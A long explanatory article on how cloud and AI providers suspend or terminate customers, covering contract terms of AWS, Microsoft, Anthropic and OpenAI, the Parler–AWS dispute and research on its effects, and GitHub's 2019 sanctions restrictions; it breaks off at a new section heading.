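# When cloud and AI providers cut off their customers

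## How can a provider cut off a customer, and what entitles it to?

Many organisations rent the computing they depend on. A firm may keep its website on machines in an Amazon data centre, its mail with Microsoft and its program code on GitHub, and it may pay Anthropic or OpenAI each time its software uses an AI model. Each of these companies is a provider, meaning that it runs computing, software or an AI model on its own systems and sells access to it. Renting saves the customer the cost of machines and staff, but the provider can stop the service because it controls the systems.

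A cutoff occurs when a provider withdraws service from an existing customer, temporarily or permanently. Breakdowns and refusals to take on new customers are not cutoffs. To cut off a customer, the provider must have the practical ability to withdraw the service after the customer has begun to rely on it. This ability, called revocability, comes from the design of the service. The contract and the law determine whether the provider may use it in a given case, so a provider can be able to cut off a customer without being entitled to.

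### What the customer rents

Servers and storage are the most basic product. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, rents out machines on which customers run programs and keep databases. A retailer may keep its website, order system and records in one AWS account, and would lose all three at once if it lost the account.

Email and identity accounts can matter more than services that look more important. An identity service checks who an employee is at each login. According to Microsoft's *For Online Services*, the part of its product terms that covers hosted software, most of these products come with an identity service called Entra ID, which can also log staff in to other companies' products. An employee whose Entra account stops working may therefore lose access to those products too.

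GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts code in repositories, which are folders that preserve every past version of the code. Developers usually have copies on their own machines too, so a cutoff rarely destroys the code. But they lose everything that runs through GitHub's servers, including shared access for a team, automated jobs and paid features.

Most business customers use AI models through an API, an interface through which their software sends requests to a model or service run by the provider. The model runs on the provider's computers, which send back an answer. The model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, stay with the provider. Customers often build their own products on an API and sell them, so one cutoff can break a product for thousands of people who have never dealt with the provider.

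### From decision to shutdown

Automated checks may prompt a provider's decision to cut off a customer. Microsoft reserves the right to run automated classifiers on the use of its AI services to detect breaches of its rules. GitHub infers customers' locations from sources including IP addresses and payment history, and restricts accounts it places in certain territories under US sanctions. Providers may also act because of an unpaid bill, an outside complaint, a letter from a government or a change in the customer's ownership.

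The provider may then give the customer notice before the cutoff. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX, which had bought the coding tool Cursor, that it intended to stop supplying Cursor with models and proposed November 12 as the shutoff date. Those 76 days were the most notice the contract provided for, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. Anthropic's customers got almost no notice that June. Anthropic received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and announced the same day that it had to disable two models for all its customers.

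A provider can cut off a customer remotely by changing the account's status in its own database. Its systems then reject the customer's passwords and API keys (secret strings that identify the account behind a request) and stop the customer's servers. A provider may also be able to restrict software on the customer's own computers. Devices that run Microsoft's programs may report licence details to the company from time to time, and under Microsoft's terms a program without a proper licence will lose some of its functions.

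How quickly a cutoff affects the customer depends on how often the service needs the provider's permission. An AI model needs it for every request, so the next request fails. A website goes offline when its servers stop. Staff who lose their mail accounts cannot read old messages or receive new ones, but they can still open documents already saved on a laptop. Microsoft's contract puts the risk of a sudden stop on customers, who must design every application so that an interruption does not leave people, property or the environment less safe than is reasonable. A hospital or refinery that runs on Microsoft's online services is therefore supposed to have a fallback.

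Stored data can remain with the provider after a customer loses service. When a subscription expires or the customer ends it, Microsoft keeps the data for 90 days in an account with limited functions, so that the customer can extract it or renew, and then deletes it. It applies the same 90 days to its office suite, Microsoft 365, when a paid subscription "ends or is terminated". GitHub interprets US sanctions law as forbidding it to let some categories of restricted user download or delete the contents of their private repositories.

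A cut-off customer then looks for a substitute, either another provider or software it runs itself. The difficulty of switching varies widely. A program that sends plain text to one AI model can often send it to another after modest changes, but a company that has built its databases, logins and backups around one cloud faces a long migration and may have to start without access to its own data.

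These methods do not work in the same way on software that the customer holds and runs. GitHub sells a version of its product, Enterprise Server, that customers can install in their own data centres. A fully paid perpetual licence under the Microsoft Customer Agreement survives even a termination for the customer's breach. Microsoft also supplies some AI services in containers (sealed packages of software) for the customer's own hardware, and acknowledges that it does not control the environment they run in. Model weights are the clearest case, since whoever holds a copy can run it without the provider. The provider has no account to disable, though it can still refuse updates and support, or sue over the licence. Some installed software does depend on a licence check or a link to the provider for billing, and governments can forbid the sale in the first place. GitHub, for example, may not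 sell Enterprise Server to Iran or North Korea.

### Five ways to withdraw a service

A suspension stops service but can be lifted, whereas a termination ends the contract. The contract's obligations continue during a suspension, so an AWS customer remains liable for charges it runs up while suspended, although AWS may choose not to bill them. AWS may terminate at once if the customer has not fixed the problem within 30 days of a suspension. The Microsoft Online Subscription Agreement, an older text from March 2019 that was still on the company's site in September 2026, sets the limit at 60 days, after which Microsoft may end the subscription and delete the data with no retention period. The same agreement also allows Microsoft to terminate if it has suspended the customer more than twice in twelve months.

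A provider can refuse to renew a contract without accusing the customer of any wrongdoing. It fulfills the current contract to the last day and declines to sign another. The customer has time to prepare if the contract has a year left, but very little if it is on monthly terms.

A provider can also keep an existing service going but withhold new versions. OpenAI combined this with notice of termination when it cut off Cursor. Cursor was to keep the models it had until the shutoff date, but OpenAI would not supply future ones. This can hurt a company that sells a coding tool, because the newest model is a large part of what its customers pay for, and its competitors will have it.

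Finally, a provider can withdraw a product from everyone. Usually it is retiring an old service. AWS must give customers at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues a material function that they use, but it need not give the full 12 months in an emergency, in a dispute over intellectual property or where the law requires the change. Microsoft may withdraw a product from a whole country where local regulation makes it a hardship to offer, and customers who lose a subscription as a result are refunded only the fees for the unused period. The Anthropic shutdown of June 2026 also affected everyone, although the government's order concerned only foreign nationals.

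### What the contracts allow

Most customers accept a provider's standard terms with a click, but large buyers often negotiate. OpenAI typically uses custom contracts for partners the size of SpaceX, and OpenAI's right to leave the Cursor deal came from a change-of-ownership clause that an ordinary customer would not have. The clauses below come from an AWS agreement last updated on June 1, 2026, an Asian regional version of the Microsoft Customer Agreement, Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service, and the May 2025 version of the OpenAI Services Agreement.

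| Provider | Notice to end the contract without fault | Grounds for suspension | Warning before suspension | Customer's data after the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 30 days | Security risk, possible harm to systems, possible liability or fraud, material breach, non-payment, insolvency | Notice at the moment of suspension | 30 days to retrieve it, but no such right after termination for cause or at a government's request |
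| Microsoft | 60 days, and subscriptions run to their end | Material breach | Notice "when reasonable" | 90 days to extract it after a subscription ends |
| Anthropic | 30 days | Risk to or attack on the service, breach of the rules on use, a legal bar, a material rise in cost, loss of a vendor | Reasonable efforts to notify, no fixed period | No retrieval period in the termination clause |
| OpenAI | No general right during the term; 30 days' notice of non-renewal | A legal requirement, breach, a security emergency, non-payment | Reasonable efforts to notify, none where necessary | OpenAI deletes it within 30 days |

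The 30- and 60-day periods in the table make the customer's position look stronger than it is. All four companies also give a customer 30 days to cure a material breach before terminating the contract, with some exceptions at AWS. But each provider can suspend the service first, with little or no warning, and the customer must then argue its case while its systems are down. For a business that cannot survive a week offline, the suspension clause matters more than the termination terms.

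The usual ground for cutting off a customer is a breach of the acceptable use policy, the part of a provider's terms that lists what customers may not do with the service. Microsoft's list includes spam, malware, cryptocurrency mining and attempts to extract an AI model's weights. Anthropic's terms incorporate a usage policy and a list of supported countries, and they ban building competing products. Customers are also responsible for their own users. An AWS customer that learns of a user's violation must suspend that user immediately, and AWS may suspend the customer for the violation.

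Providers can rewrite these policies, so the grounds for a cutoff can change after a customer has signed up. AWS can modify its agreement by posting a new version, which takes effect when posted. Anthropic's changes take effect after 30 days, or immediately if they are made because of a change in the law. Microsoft, by contrast, keeps the terms of a subscription fixed until renewal, except for terms covering new features.

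Some grounds involve no misconduct. AWS need only "reasonably determine" that a customer's use could expose AWS or anyone else to liability, so a credible threat of a lawsuit might be enough, whatever the suit's merits. Anthropic may suspend a customer if providing the service would become materially more expensive, or if one of its own vendors cuts it off. AWS may terminate immediately if it loses a partner whose technology it uses. A provider's loss of its own supplier can therefore cut off a customer that has broken no rule and may not know the supplier exists.

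OpenAI has narrowed one ground for suspending customers and widened another. Its *Business Terms*, which appear to be older than its *Services Agreement*, allowed it to suspend a customer over a credible risk of "harm or liability", or for repeated or material breaches of its policies. The *Services Agreement* replaces the liability ground with a narrower one, a security emergency, but allows suspension for any policy violation. The *Business Terms* also committed OpenAI to make reasonable efforts to let the customer resolve the issue before a suspension, while the *Services Agreement* commits it to make reasonable efforts to restore access promptly once the customer has resolved the issue.

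The four companies also differ in what a government must do before they may cut off service. OpenAI may suspend a customer when the law requires it to. Anthropic may terminate immediately if it "reasonably believes" that the law prohibits the supply. Microsoft may withdraw a product from a country if it believes that its terms might conflict with a regulation there. AWS may terminate immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", which need not have legal force. An AWS customer terminated on these grounds also loses the 30 days for retrieving data, because the exception to that period covers government requests as well as breaches. The agreement tells customers to keep their own backups.

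Under the liability clauses, the customer nearly always bears the loss from a mistaken suspension. Each company excludes lost profits and caps its liability at roughly the fees of the past 12 months, with exceptions that differ between the contracts. If a shop that pays AWS $2,000 a month lost $1 million in sales because of a mistaken suspension, the cap would be $24,000. The shop might not get even that, since AWS also excludes liability for the unavailability of the service as such. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension, and its general exclusions include the cost of buying a substitute. OpenAI lifts its cap in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so a wronged customer could recover more in those cases.

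If an OpenAI contract terminates for any reason except OpenAI's own fault, the customer immediately owes whatever remains unpaid of its minimum commitment. OpenAI may also suspend or cancel the customer's remaining prepaid credits.

Under the contract, a provider that wrongly cuts off a customer loses little beyond the business and some of its reputation. Courts and statutes also set limits. Damages capped at a year's fees, and paid perhaps two years later, will not save a business that is offline today. The most important remedy in an emergency is therefore an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, which a court sometimes grants before it has decided the case.

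### Three sources of a cutoff

The contracts set out what a provider may do, but not why it would turn away a paying customer. It would do so because of its own rules, its commercial interest, or a government's order.

Two of the main cases arose under the provider's rules on use. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler over posts that encouraged violence. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit after press reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

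A provider's commercial interest is clearest when the customer is a competitor. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies cut off or restricted rivals, sometimes over distillation, which means training one AI model on another's outputs to give it the other's abilities.

Governments act mainly through sanctions and export controls. Sanctions are legal bans on dealing with listed people, companies or territories. Export controls require permission to supply certain goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. In 2019, US sanctions led GitHub to restrict the accounts of developers in places such as Iran and Crimea. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the company. The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline was an export control directive.

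To avoid legal risk, a provider that faces a vague legal duty may refuse more business than the law requires, which is called over-compliance. The liability clauses in its contracts make this the cheaper choice, because a provider owes at most a year's fees for wrongly dropping a lawful customer but risks a government penalty for wrongly serving a sanctioned one.

Rule enforcement and commercial motives are just as hard to separate. In the Cursor case, OpenAI cited its rules, saying it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, given what it described as past violations by Elon Musk's companies. Those companies include xAI, which competes with OpenAI, and The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* treated the decision as an escalation of the feud between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Both accounts can be true. A provider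 may also use a threatened or actual cutoff as leverage, to win something other than an end to the harm it complains of, such as a better price, a concession or a change in the customer's behaviour elsewhere. It may threaten a cutoff that it has no wish to carry out. The notice may look the same in every case, since a provider with a broad suspension clause seldom has to state more than the clause number.

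## Why did Amazon drop Parler, and what did it achieve?

Parler, a social network launched in August 2018 as a conservative alternative to Twitter, rented its servers from AWS. In January 2021, days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, AWS suspended Parler's account and the whole network went offline. Few cutoffs are as well documented. Parler sued, which put the contract and the dispute over it before a judge. Thousands of Americans were also letting a market-research company track their browsing at the time, so researchers could later see where Parler's users went.

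### Parler's rules and Amazon's

Parler stayed small for most of its first year. Its users wrote fewer than 10,000 posts and comments a week until June 2019, according to *An Early Look at the Parler Online Social Network* (2021). It then grew in bursts, often after Twitter had angered a group of its users. Saudis who complained of censorship on Twitter joined in June 2019. A year later, Twitter began flagging President Trump's posts, and Parler ran a campaign called "Twexit" to draw users from Twitter. The election of November 2020 brought nearly a million downloads in a week. By January 2021, Parler's chief executive, John Matze, said it had 15 million accounts.

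Parler had about 30 employees in 2020 and moderated as little as it could. Its guidelines promised to keep the removal of users and posts to "the absolute minimum". Its policy chief, Amy Peikoff, wrote in an email on November 19, 2020 that a post using a racial slur about Michelle Obama did not break Parler's rules, according to an NPR report published by LAist, *Why SkySilk Came Out of Nowhere To Save Parler After Capitol Riot*.

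AWS had much broader rules. Its acceptable use policy banned "illegal, harmful, or offensive" use and defined banned content to include anything "otherwise objectionable". Parler's contract required it to make sure its users' posts complied. Parler was therefore promising its users one standard and AWS another, and it could continue doing so only as long as AWS did not enforce its rules.

The two companies disagree about what happened next. AWS told the court that it had received reports of posts inciting violence, raised them with Parler repeatedly over several weeks, and got slow or inadequate answers. Matze swore that AWS knew Parler was working on its moderation, and that AWS had seemed eager to expand their business relationship. Both accounts may be accurate, since AWS is large enough that its salespeople could have been seeking more business from Parler while other staff were complaining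 about it.

### From the Capitol to the shutdown

On January 6, 2021, Trump supporters who wanted to overturn his election defeat stormed the Capitol. Some had used Parler, among other services, to plan for the day. Twitter and Facebook banned Trump on January 8. People speculated that he would move to Parler, and Parler said installations of its app rose by 355%. The company fell behind on moderation and later acknowledged a backlog of 26,000 posts that "potentially encouraged violence".

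Google removed Parler from its app store on January 8. Apple gave Parler 24 hours to submit a plan for better moderation and removed the app on January 9. These removals stopped new installations, but people who already had the app could keep using it.

Also on January 9, AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend the company's account at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time the next day, between one and two days later. AWS said that Parler had no "effective process" for complying with the terms of service and that, after the events in Washington, there was a serious risk its content would incite more violence. Amazon cited 98 examples of violent posts, according to LAist, but its complaint was as much about Parler's ability to moderate as about any particular post.

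Parler went offline during the night of January 10. The website and every installed copy of the app stopped working because both depended on the same servers. Other suppliers left at about the same time. Parler's two-factor login broke when Twilio left, Okta withdrew an identity service that gave staff access to some of their tools, and a database company ended its contract. Matze said even Parler's lawyers had dropped the company.

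### Why the judge refused to restore the service

Parler sued in the federal court in Seattle on the morning of January 11 and asked for an emergency order. Its lawyers had not certified that they had tried to notify Amazon or explained why notice should not be required, so Judge Barbara Rothstein ordered them to give it. She then took written arguments from both sides and held a video hearing on January 14. She denied the request a week later in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). The ruling came ten days after the suit, which is quick for a court, but Parler was offline the whole time.

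To win a preliminary injunction, a customer must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of fairness favours it, and that an injunction serves the public interest. The appeals court for the western states also allows an injunction when there are "serious questions" about the merits, if the balance of hardships tips sharply towards the customer and it meets the tests on harm and the public interest. Rothstein found that none of Parler's three legal claims was likely to succeed.

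Parler claimed that AWS had violated antitrust law by cutting it off to help Twitter. It sued under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements in restraint of trade, so it had to show that AWS and Twitter had made such an agreement. Parler offered no evidence that the two companies had been in contact, and an AWS executive swore that he knew of no such discussion. Parler also argued that Twitter carried the same kind of posts and had kept its service. But AWS did not host Twitter's feed and so could not suspend it. The companies had announced a hosting deal in December 2020 but had not yet carried it out.

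The contract claim is the most instructive for other customers. One clause let either side terminate if the other had not fixed a material breach within 30 days of notice, and Parler argued that AWS owed it those 30 days. Rothstein pointed to the next clause, which let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, which it had whenever a customer was in breach. Parler did not deny that some of its users' posts broke the policy, so AWS could act at once. AWS insisted that it had only suspended Parler, but Rothstein found that this made no difference at this stage because the contract allowed suspension and termination on the same grounds. On this reading, a customer in breach gets 30 days only if AWS chooses to use the first clause.

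In *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, the lawyer Venkat Balasubramani thought this result felt unfair, because both sides should normally have to keep to a contract's notice period. He still considered a contract claim against a host close to hopeless, because these agreements always reserve a right to suspend. Goldman, a law professor who added comments to the post, had no sympathy for the claim.

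Parler also alleged that AWS had unlawfully interfered with its business relationships. This claim failed along with the other two. It required an improper purpose or improper means, and a company that exercises its contractual rights in good faith has neither.

Rothstein could have stopped there, but she also considered the remaining tests. Parler claimed that the shutdown threatened it with "extinction". She accepted that such harm might be irreparable but made no finding on whether it was likely. She noted that Parler had weakened its case by conceding that money could compensate for much of the harm. If the contract limited damages as AWS's current terms do, Parler could recover no more than about a year's fees. Parler's improved moderation system was not ready, so an order to restore service would have brought back the same violent content. She rejected any suggestion that the public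 interest favoured such an order.

The judge did not dismiss the lawsuit. The parties had not yet exchanged evidence, and she was predicting who would win. She also did not rule on the constitutional right to free speech, because the First Amendment restrains governments and Parler did not claim that Amazon had violated it.

### The defence the court never reached

Amazon had another defence, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law of 1996. Under this law, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher of something another person posted, so someone defamed on a social network can usually sue the author but not the network or its host. The law also protects a service from civil liability when it restricts access in good faith to material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects the material.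 A host can therefore leave most posts up or take them down without much fear of a civil suit. The law does not protect against federal criminal charges.

Rothstein's order does not mention Section 230, which left open whether that law covers a host that drops an entire customer, as opposed to a website that deletes a post. Public Citizen's *District Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler* called some of Amazon's argument disturbing, because Amazon suggested that Section 230 could defeat even an antitrust claim over content removed to harm competition. If courts accepted this, a provider that wanted to hurt a competitor could try to defend itself by citing its opinion of the competitor's content. Amazon did not need this argument against Parler because Parler's evidence of a conspiracy was so weak.

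### How the litigation ended

Parler withdrew the federal case on March 2, 2021, while keeping the right to sue again, and filed a new one in a Washington state court the same day. It was back online by then, which had made moot its original claim that Amazon had effectively killed its business, according to Government Technology's *Conservative Social Media Platform Moves to Sue Amazon*. The new complaint had 15 counts, including defamation, negligence and breach of contract. GeekWire reported that Parler claimed to have lost tens of millions of current and future users and hundreds of millions of dollars a year in advertising. The network had 15 million accounts. Amazon replied that Parler had been "unable or unwilling" to remove violent content promptly, Data Center Dynamics reported.

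The two sides then spent months arguing about which court should hear the case. Amazon moved it to federal court on March 3, arguing that the companies were citizens of different states. Rothstein sent it back in September. According to Midpage's summary of the ruling, one of Parler's indirect owners was a trust whose trustee was a Delaware company, which made Parler a citizen of Delaware, like Amazon. There appears to be no later published decision on the merits. The closest thing to a judgment is Rothstein's earlier reading of the contract, made in ten days and before the two sides had exchanged evidence.

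### Parler's return and decline

Parler was down for five weeks. On January 9, Matze had predicted that it might be down for up to a week. LAist reported that six other web hosts refused Parler. It moved its domain name to Epik, a company known for serving far-right sites, and put up a single static page on January 17. DDoS-Guard, a Russian-owned company, for a time protected that page against attacks that flood a site with traffic.

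Parler returned on February 15 with a new host, SkySilk, a little-known Los Angeles company with fewer than 50 employees. SkySilk's chief executive, Kevin Matossian, told NPR that he found the unchecked power of big technology companies as frightening as the hatred on some websites. He also admitted that the publicity was good for business. WHYY's *After weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host* reported that at first the site ran very slowly on computers, did not seem to work on phones and was not accepting new users. Posts from before the shutdown were gone.

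Parler's new rules were only a little stricter. Parler said it would use people and software to look for violent content, and it hid posts attacking people for their race, sex or religion behind a filter that readers could click through. Otherwise it banned only posts that broke the law. Apple secured a further change. On February 25 it refused to readmit the app because it could still easily find slurs and Nazi symbols there. It relented in May, when Parler offered an iPhone version that blocked posts Parler had identified as hateful, though the same posts stayed on the website. Google readmitted the app only in September 2022. Apple and Google could hold out for changes because Parler wanted to return to their app stores, but Amazon had no such leverage once Parler had a new host.

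The stricter rules may have changed how people wrote. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) compared posts from before and after the changes and found statistically significant drops in all its measures of toxic language. Links to conspiracy and pseudoscience sites also fell, but links to other questionable sources rose. Some users had already left for other fringe sites, so less toxic language on Parler does not show that those people had changed.

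Parler never regained its position. It had between 700,000 and a million active users in January 2022, compared with about 2.3 million daily a year earlier. A new owner bought it in April 2023, shut the site down the same day and sold it in December. The former parent company filed for bankruptcy in April 2024 with debts of more than $10 million, according to Law360's *Parlement Technologies, Inc*. Parler later returned to Apple's store by invitation only, but in August 2026 Law360's *Parler Backers Hijacked Social Media Co. From CEO, Jury Told* called the app "defunct".

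It is hard to tell how much of this decline Amazon caused. Parler also lost both app stores, one of them for 20 months. Its board fired Matze on January 29, 2021. At the trial over his firing, his lawyers argued that Rebekah Mercer, the donor who financed Parler, and the commentator Dan Bongino had used the fallout from the Capitol attack to force him out and take his 40% stake. The defendants blamed "gross incompetence". The jury awarded him $11.08 million in October 2026, according to CVN's *John Matze v Parler, et al* (2026). Parler also faced new competition from Truth Social, which Trump opened in 2022, and from Twitter, which let many banned users return after Elon Musk bought it later that year. Parler might have faded anyway, but the shutdown came in the week when demand for it was highest.

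### Where the users went

Amazon said its aim was to protect the public, so what Parler's users did matters more here than Parler's finances. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence. It used two panels run by the Nielsen Company, which pays people to install tracking software on their devices. The panels covered 76,677 US desktop users and 36,028 mobile users from August 2020 to June 2021. The tracking recorded visits to every fringe platform on the study's list, including visits by people who never posted. The list included Gab, Rumble, Telegram, BitChute, 4chan, 8kun and MeWe.

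Across the panels, visits to Parler fell after January 11, but visits to other fringe sites rose so much that total fringe use was higher during the shutdown than before it. The Capitol attack could have drawn new people to these sites even without the shutdown, so the researchers compared two groups to test whether the shutdown caused the rise. The Parler group (135 desktop users and 209 mobile users) had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020. The comparison group (265 desktop users and 387 mobile users) had spent more than three minutes on other fringe sites that month but less than three on Parler. The researchers matched the groups on demographic traits and earlier activity.

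They then used a method called difference-in-differences. For each group, they measured how much the chance of visiting a site on a given day changed between December and the shutdown period, then subtracted the comparison group's change from the Parler group's. For example, if the Parler group's chance of visiting other fringe sites rose by 15 percentage points and the comparison group's by 4, they would attribute the remaining 11 points to the shutdown. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the shutdown, which is more plausible because they had moved in parallel during December.

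| Effect on the chance of a visit on a given day, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 (−10.4 to −4.4) | −17.6 (−21.7 to −13.5) |
| Other fringe sites | +10.9 (5.9 to 15.9) | +15.9 (10.2 to 21.7) |
| All fringe sites, including Parler | Small, not statistically significant | Small, not statistically significant |

Parler's users went elsewhere and visited fringe sites about as often as before. Their use of mainstream sites such as YouTube and Twitter did not change significantly either. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that shutting down one large fringe platform alone did not reduce the use of such platforms, and suggest that acting against several at once, or before a crisis, might work better.

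The finding is reasonably solid, but it rests on 344 Parler users, which may be too few to detect a small net reduction. The researchers also treat Parler as offline until February 25, ten days after the press reported that it was back for existing users, so the "shutdown" period includes some use of Parler. A more serious problem is that Twitter was banning Trump and many of his supporters in the same days. If those bans affected Parler's users more than the comparison group, some of the increase on other fringe sites resulted from Twitter's bans rather than Amazon's decision.

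Visits are also an imperfect measure of danger. In its email, AWS cited the risk of further violence in the days ahead, and people on Parler had been calling for another armed march on Washington before Joe Biden's inauguration on January 20. The shutdown scattered them across many sites during those days. That could have made it harder for them to organise, even if each person spent just as many days on fringe sites. It could also have moved the planning to private Telegram channels, which would have been harder for the police to follow. The study measured neither effect, so it remains unproven that the cutoff either prevented violence or made things worse.

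Other kinds of bans have had clearer results. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* tracked two groups that moved to a substitute site, Voat, after Reddit banned them, and found that members were generally less active there than they had been on Reddit. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that bans on individual influencers reduced the attention they received across the internet. One possible explanation is that an influencer who loses a mainstream platform loses an audience that will not follow them to a fringe site. Parler's users were already on a fringe site and had others to go to.

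### Should a host judge its customers' speech?

The most common objection to Amazon's decision concerned its role as a host. A social network can delete a single post, but a host that drops a social network removes everything on it, including the posts of millions of people who have broken no rule and have no contract with the host. Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union said he was concerned about neutrality when companies such as Amazon decide what stays online. A host is also badly placed to make fine distinctions, because it can usually act only on the whole account and its staff do not moderate the site from day to day.

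Critics also said Amazon applied its rules unevenly. Balasubramani wrote that anyone who practises internet law knows how hard it is to get a host to remove content that plainly violates its policy. He thought current events and public relations had clearly prompted Amazon's decision. Evelyn Douek, a content moderation researcher at Harvard, thought the decision was defensible but wondered whether Amazon was hosting similar amounts of violent content elsewhere. Parler's own comparison with Twitter was weaker, since AWS did not host Twitter's feed.

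Goldman replied that AWS knew some of Parler's users were inciting violence, and that Section 230 would not have protected AWS from a federal prosecution. He added that AWS would have faced public anger if it had done nothing and more violence had followed. He thought its demand was reasonable, since Parler could have stayed if it had cleaned up the site. He also thought Parler had made a bad business decision by choosing to depend on a single supplier for a service it could not do without.

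His replies are a better defence of AWS's decision to act than of its timetable. A company with about 30 employees could not have built a working moderation system in a day, and AWS, which had known about the problem for weeks, could have set a deadline in December. The argument for the short notice is that the Capitol attack had changed the risk and the inauguration was only ten days away. This is a fair argument for a temporary stop, but AWS never restored the account, even though it had called its action a suspension. The advice about a single supplier is also less helpful than it sounds, because six other hosts turned Parler down. A second supplier would have helped with a technical failure or a quarrel with Amazon alone, but not much when the whole industry was reacting to the same news.

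Amazon had been in a similar position ten years earlier. In late November 2010 WikiLeaks began to publish secret US diplomatic cables, and it moved its site to AWS to withstand attacks on its own servers. Staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, contacted Amazon about the site, and Amazon removed it on December 1. Amazon denied that the government's inquiry was the reason and cited its terms, which required customers to own the rights to their content and not use it to injure others. WikiLeaks soon reappeared on European servers. No law or court order had required Amazon to act, and critics of the Parler decision saw the case as a warning that a government may be able to get a publication it cannot lawfully ban taken down just by calling its host.

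Cloudflare, a company that speeds up websites and shields them from attack, has made similar decisions with more visible reluctance. It does not host most of the sites it protects, but attackers can quickly knock an unprotected controversial site offline. In August 2017, after a neo-Nazi rally in Charlottesville, it dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site whose operators had claimed that Cloudflare secretly shared their views. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told his staff that he had woken up in a bad mood and made the decision, and that nobody should have that power.

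Two years later Cloudflare dropped 8chan, a message board where the man accused of killing shoppers in El Paso had apparently posted his manifesto. The board returned within months as 8kun, which Horta Ribeiro and colleagues counted among the alternatives to Parler.

Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users organised harassment campaigns, was the hardest case for Cloudflare. At the end of August 2022 the company argued publicly that it should not withdraw security services over a site's content. It wrote that after it dropped the Daily Stormer and 8chan, authoritarian governments made many more demands that it stop protecting human rights organisations, often quoting its own reasons back to it. Three days later it blocked Kiwi Farms anyway, citing an immediate threat to human life. The forum was unreliable for some weeks and then returned.

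## How did US sanctions lock developers out of GitHub?

In July 2019, GitHub withdrew private repositories and paid accounts from developers in Iran, Syria and Crimea, which were under US sanctions. It did not accuse these customers of breaking its rules. GitHub, an American company, said it had no choice, whereas Amazon could have kept hosting Parler if it had been willing to take the risk.

### What US sanctions demand of a provider

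The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers the sanctions, with separate rules for each territory. The eCFR's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* forbid anyone in the US, and any US person anywhere, to supply goods, technology or services to Iran, directly or indirectly, even if they have a contract with the customer.

Under *§ 560.410 Provision of services*, a provider supplies a service to Iran if it performs the service for someone there or if someone there receives the benefit. An American company cannot avoid the ban by running the service from Europe, because the ban also covers its overseas branches. Free services can count too, and GitHub restricted some that it normally gives away. GeekWire reported that when Twitter users urged GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, to move the company abroad or defy the sanctions, he replied that any company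 doing business in the US must obey US trade law.

The maximum civil penalty for each violation is now $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A free account has no transaction value, so the fixed sum would apply. If OFAC treated a thousand free accounts as a thousand violations, the maximum would be $377.7 million. A person who breaks the rules wilfully can also go to prison for up to 20 years.

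The rules exempt personal communications that transfer nothing of value. They also exempt information that already exists, such as a finished book, but not work still in progress or most exports of software. This makes a code host hard to classify, since people use it both to publish finished code and to write new code together.

OFAC can license activity that the rules would otherwise forbid. Any company that meets the conditions of a general licence can use it without applying, while a specific licence permits one applicant to carry out a stated activity. The general licence for internet services, as it stood in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), covered "personal communications" such as chat, email and social networking. GitHub used the same phrase in 2019 to explain why it could keep public repositories open. A private repository where a firm develops a product is much harder to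 describe as personal communication.

### The restrictions of July 2019

Anatoliy Kashkin, a Russian developer living in Crimea, announced on July 24 that GitHub had restricted his account. He had used it for his blog and for GameHub, a Linux program that gathers games from several stores in one place, and he warned that he might be unable to maintain GameHub. A day later, a blog post by Shahin Sorkh about life as a developer in Iran disappeared from GitHub's web hosting, according to IASGE's *U.S. Sanctions Impact on the Git Community*. Programmers had been sharing the post widely five days earlier.

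Friedman confirmed the restrictions on July 28. Users in the affected places lost access to private repositories, paid organisation accounts and GitHub's marketplace for developer tools. He said public repositories remained available everywhere, but Sorkh's public blog was offline.

The US ban on trade with Iran had been in force since the 1990s, and no new ban prompted these restrictions. On its support page, GitHub said only that it had "recently made some required changes" to comply with trade law. It had evidently changed how it read or enforced the existing rules, but it did not explain why it did so that summer.

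GitHub gave no advance warning because it did not believe US law allowed it to, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub Blocks Iran, Syria and Crimea-Based Users (Update)* (2019). The company did not explain its legal reasoning. One plausible reason is the criminal penalty for wilful violations. A provider that has concluded a service is illegal knowingly breaks the law by continuing it for another week, even if only to give customers time to leave.

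OFAC can, however, authorise such a week. In August 2026 it suspended five general licences for Iran, including those for academic exchanges and family remittances, and issued a temporary licence that gave people until September 8 to wind down their dealings. OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) is dated August 24, so they had 15 days, while GitHub's users had no such period.

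### Who got caught

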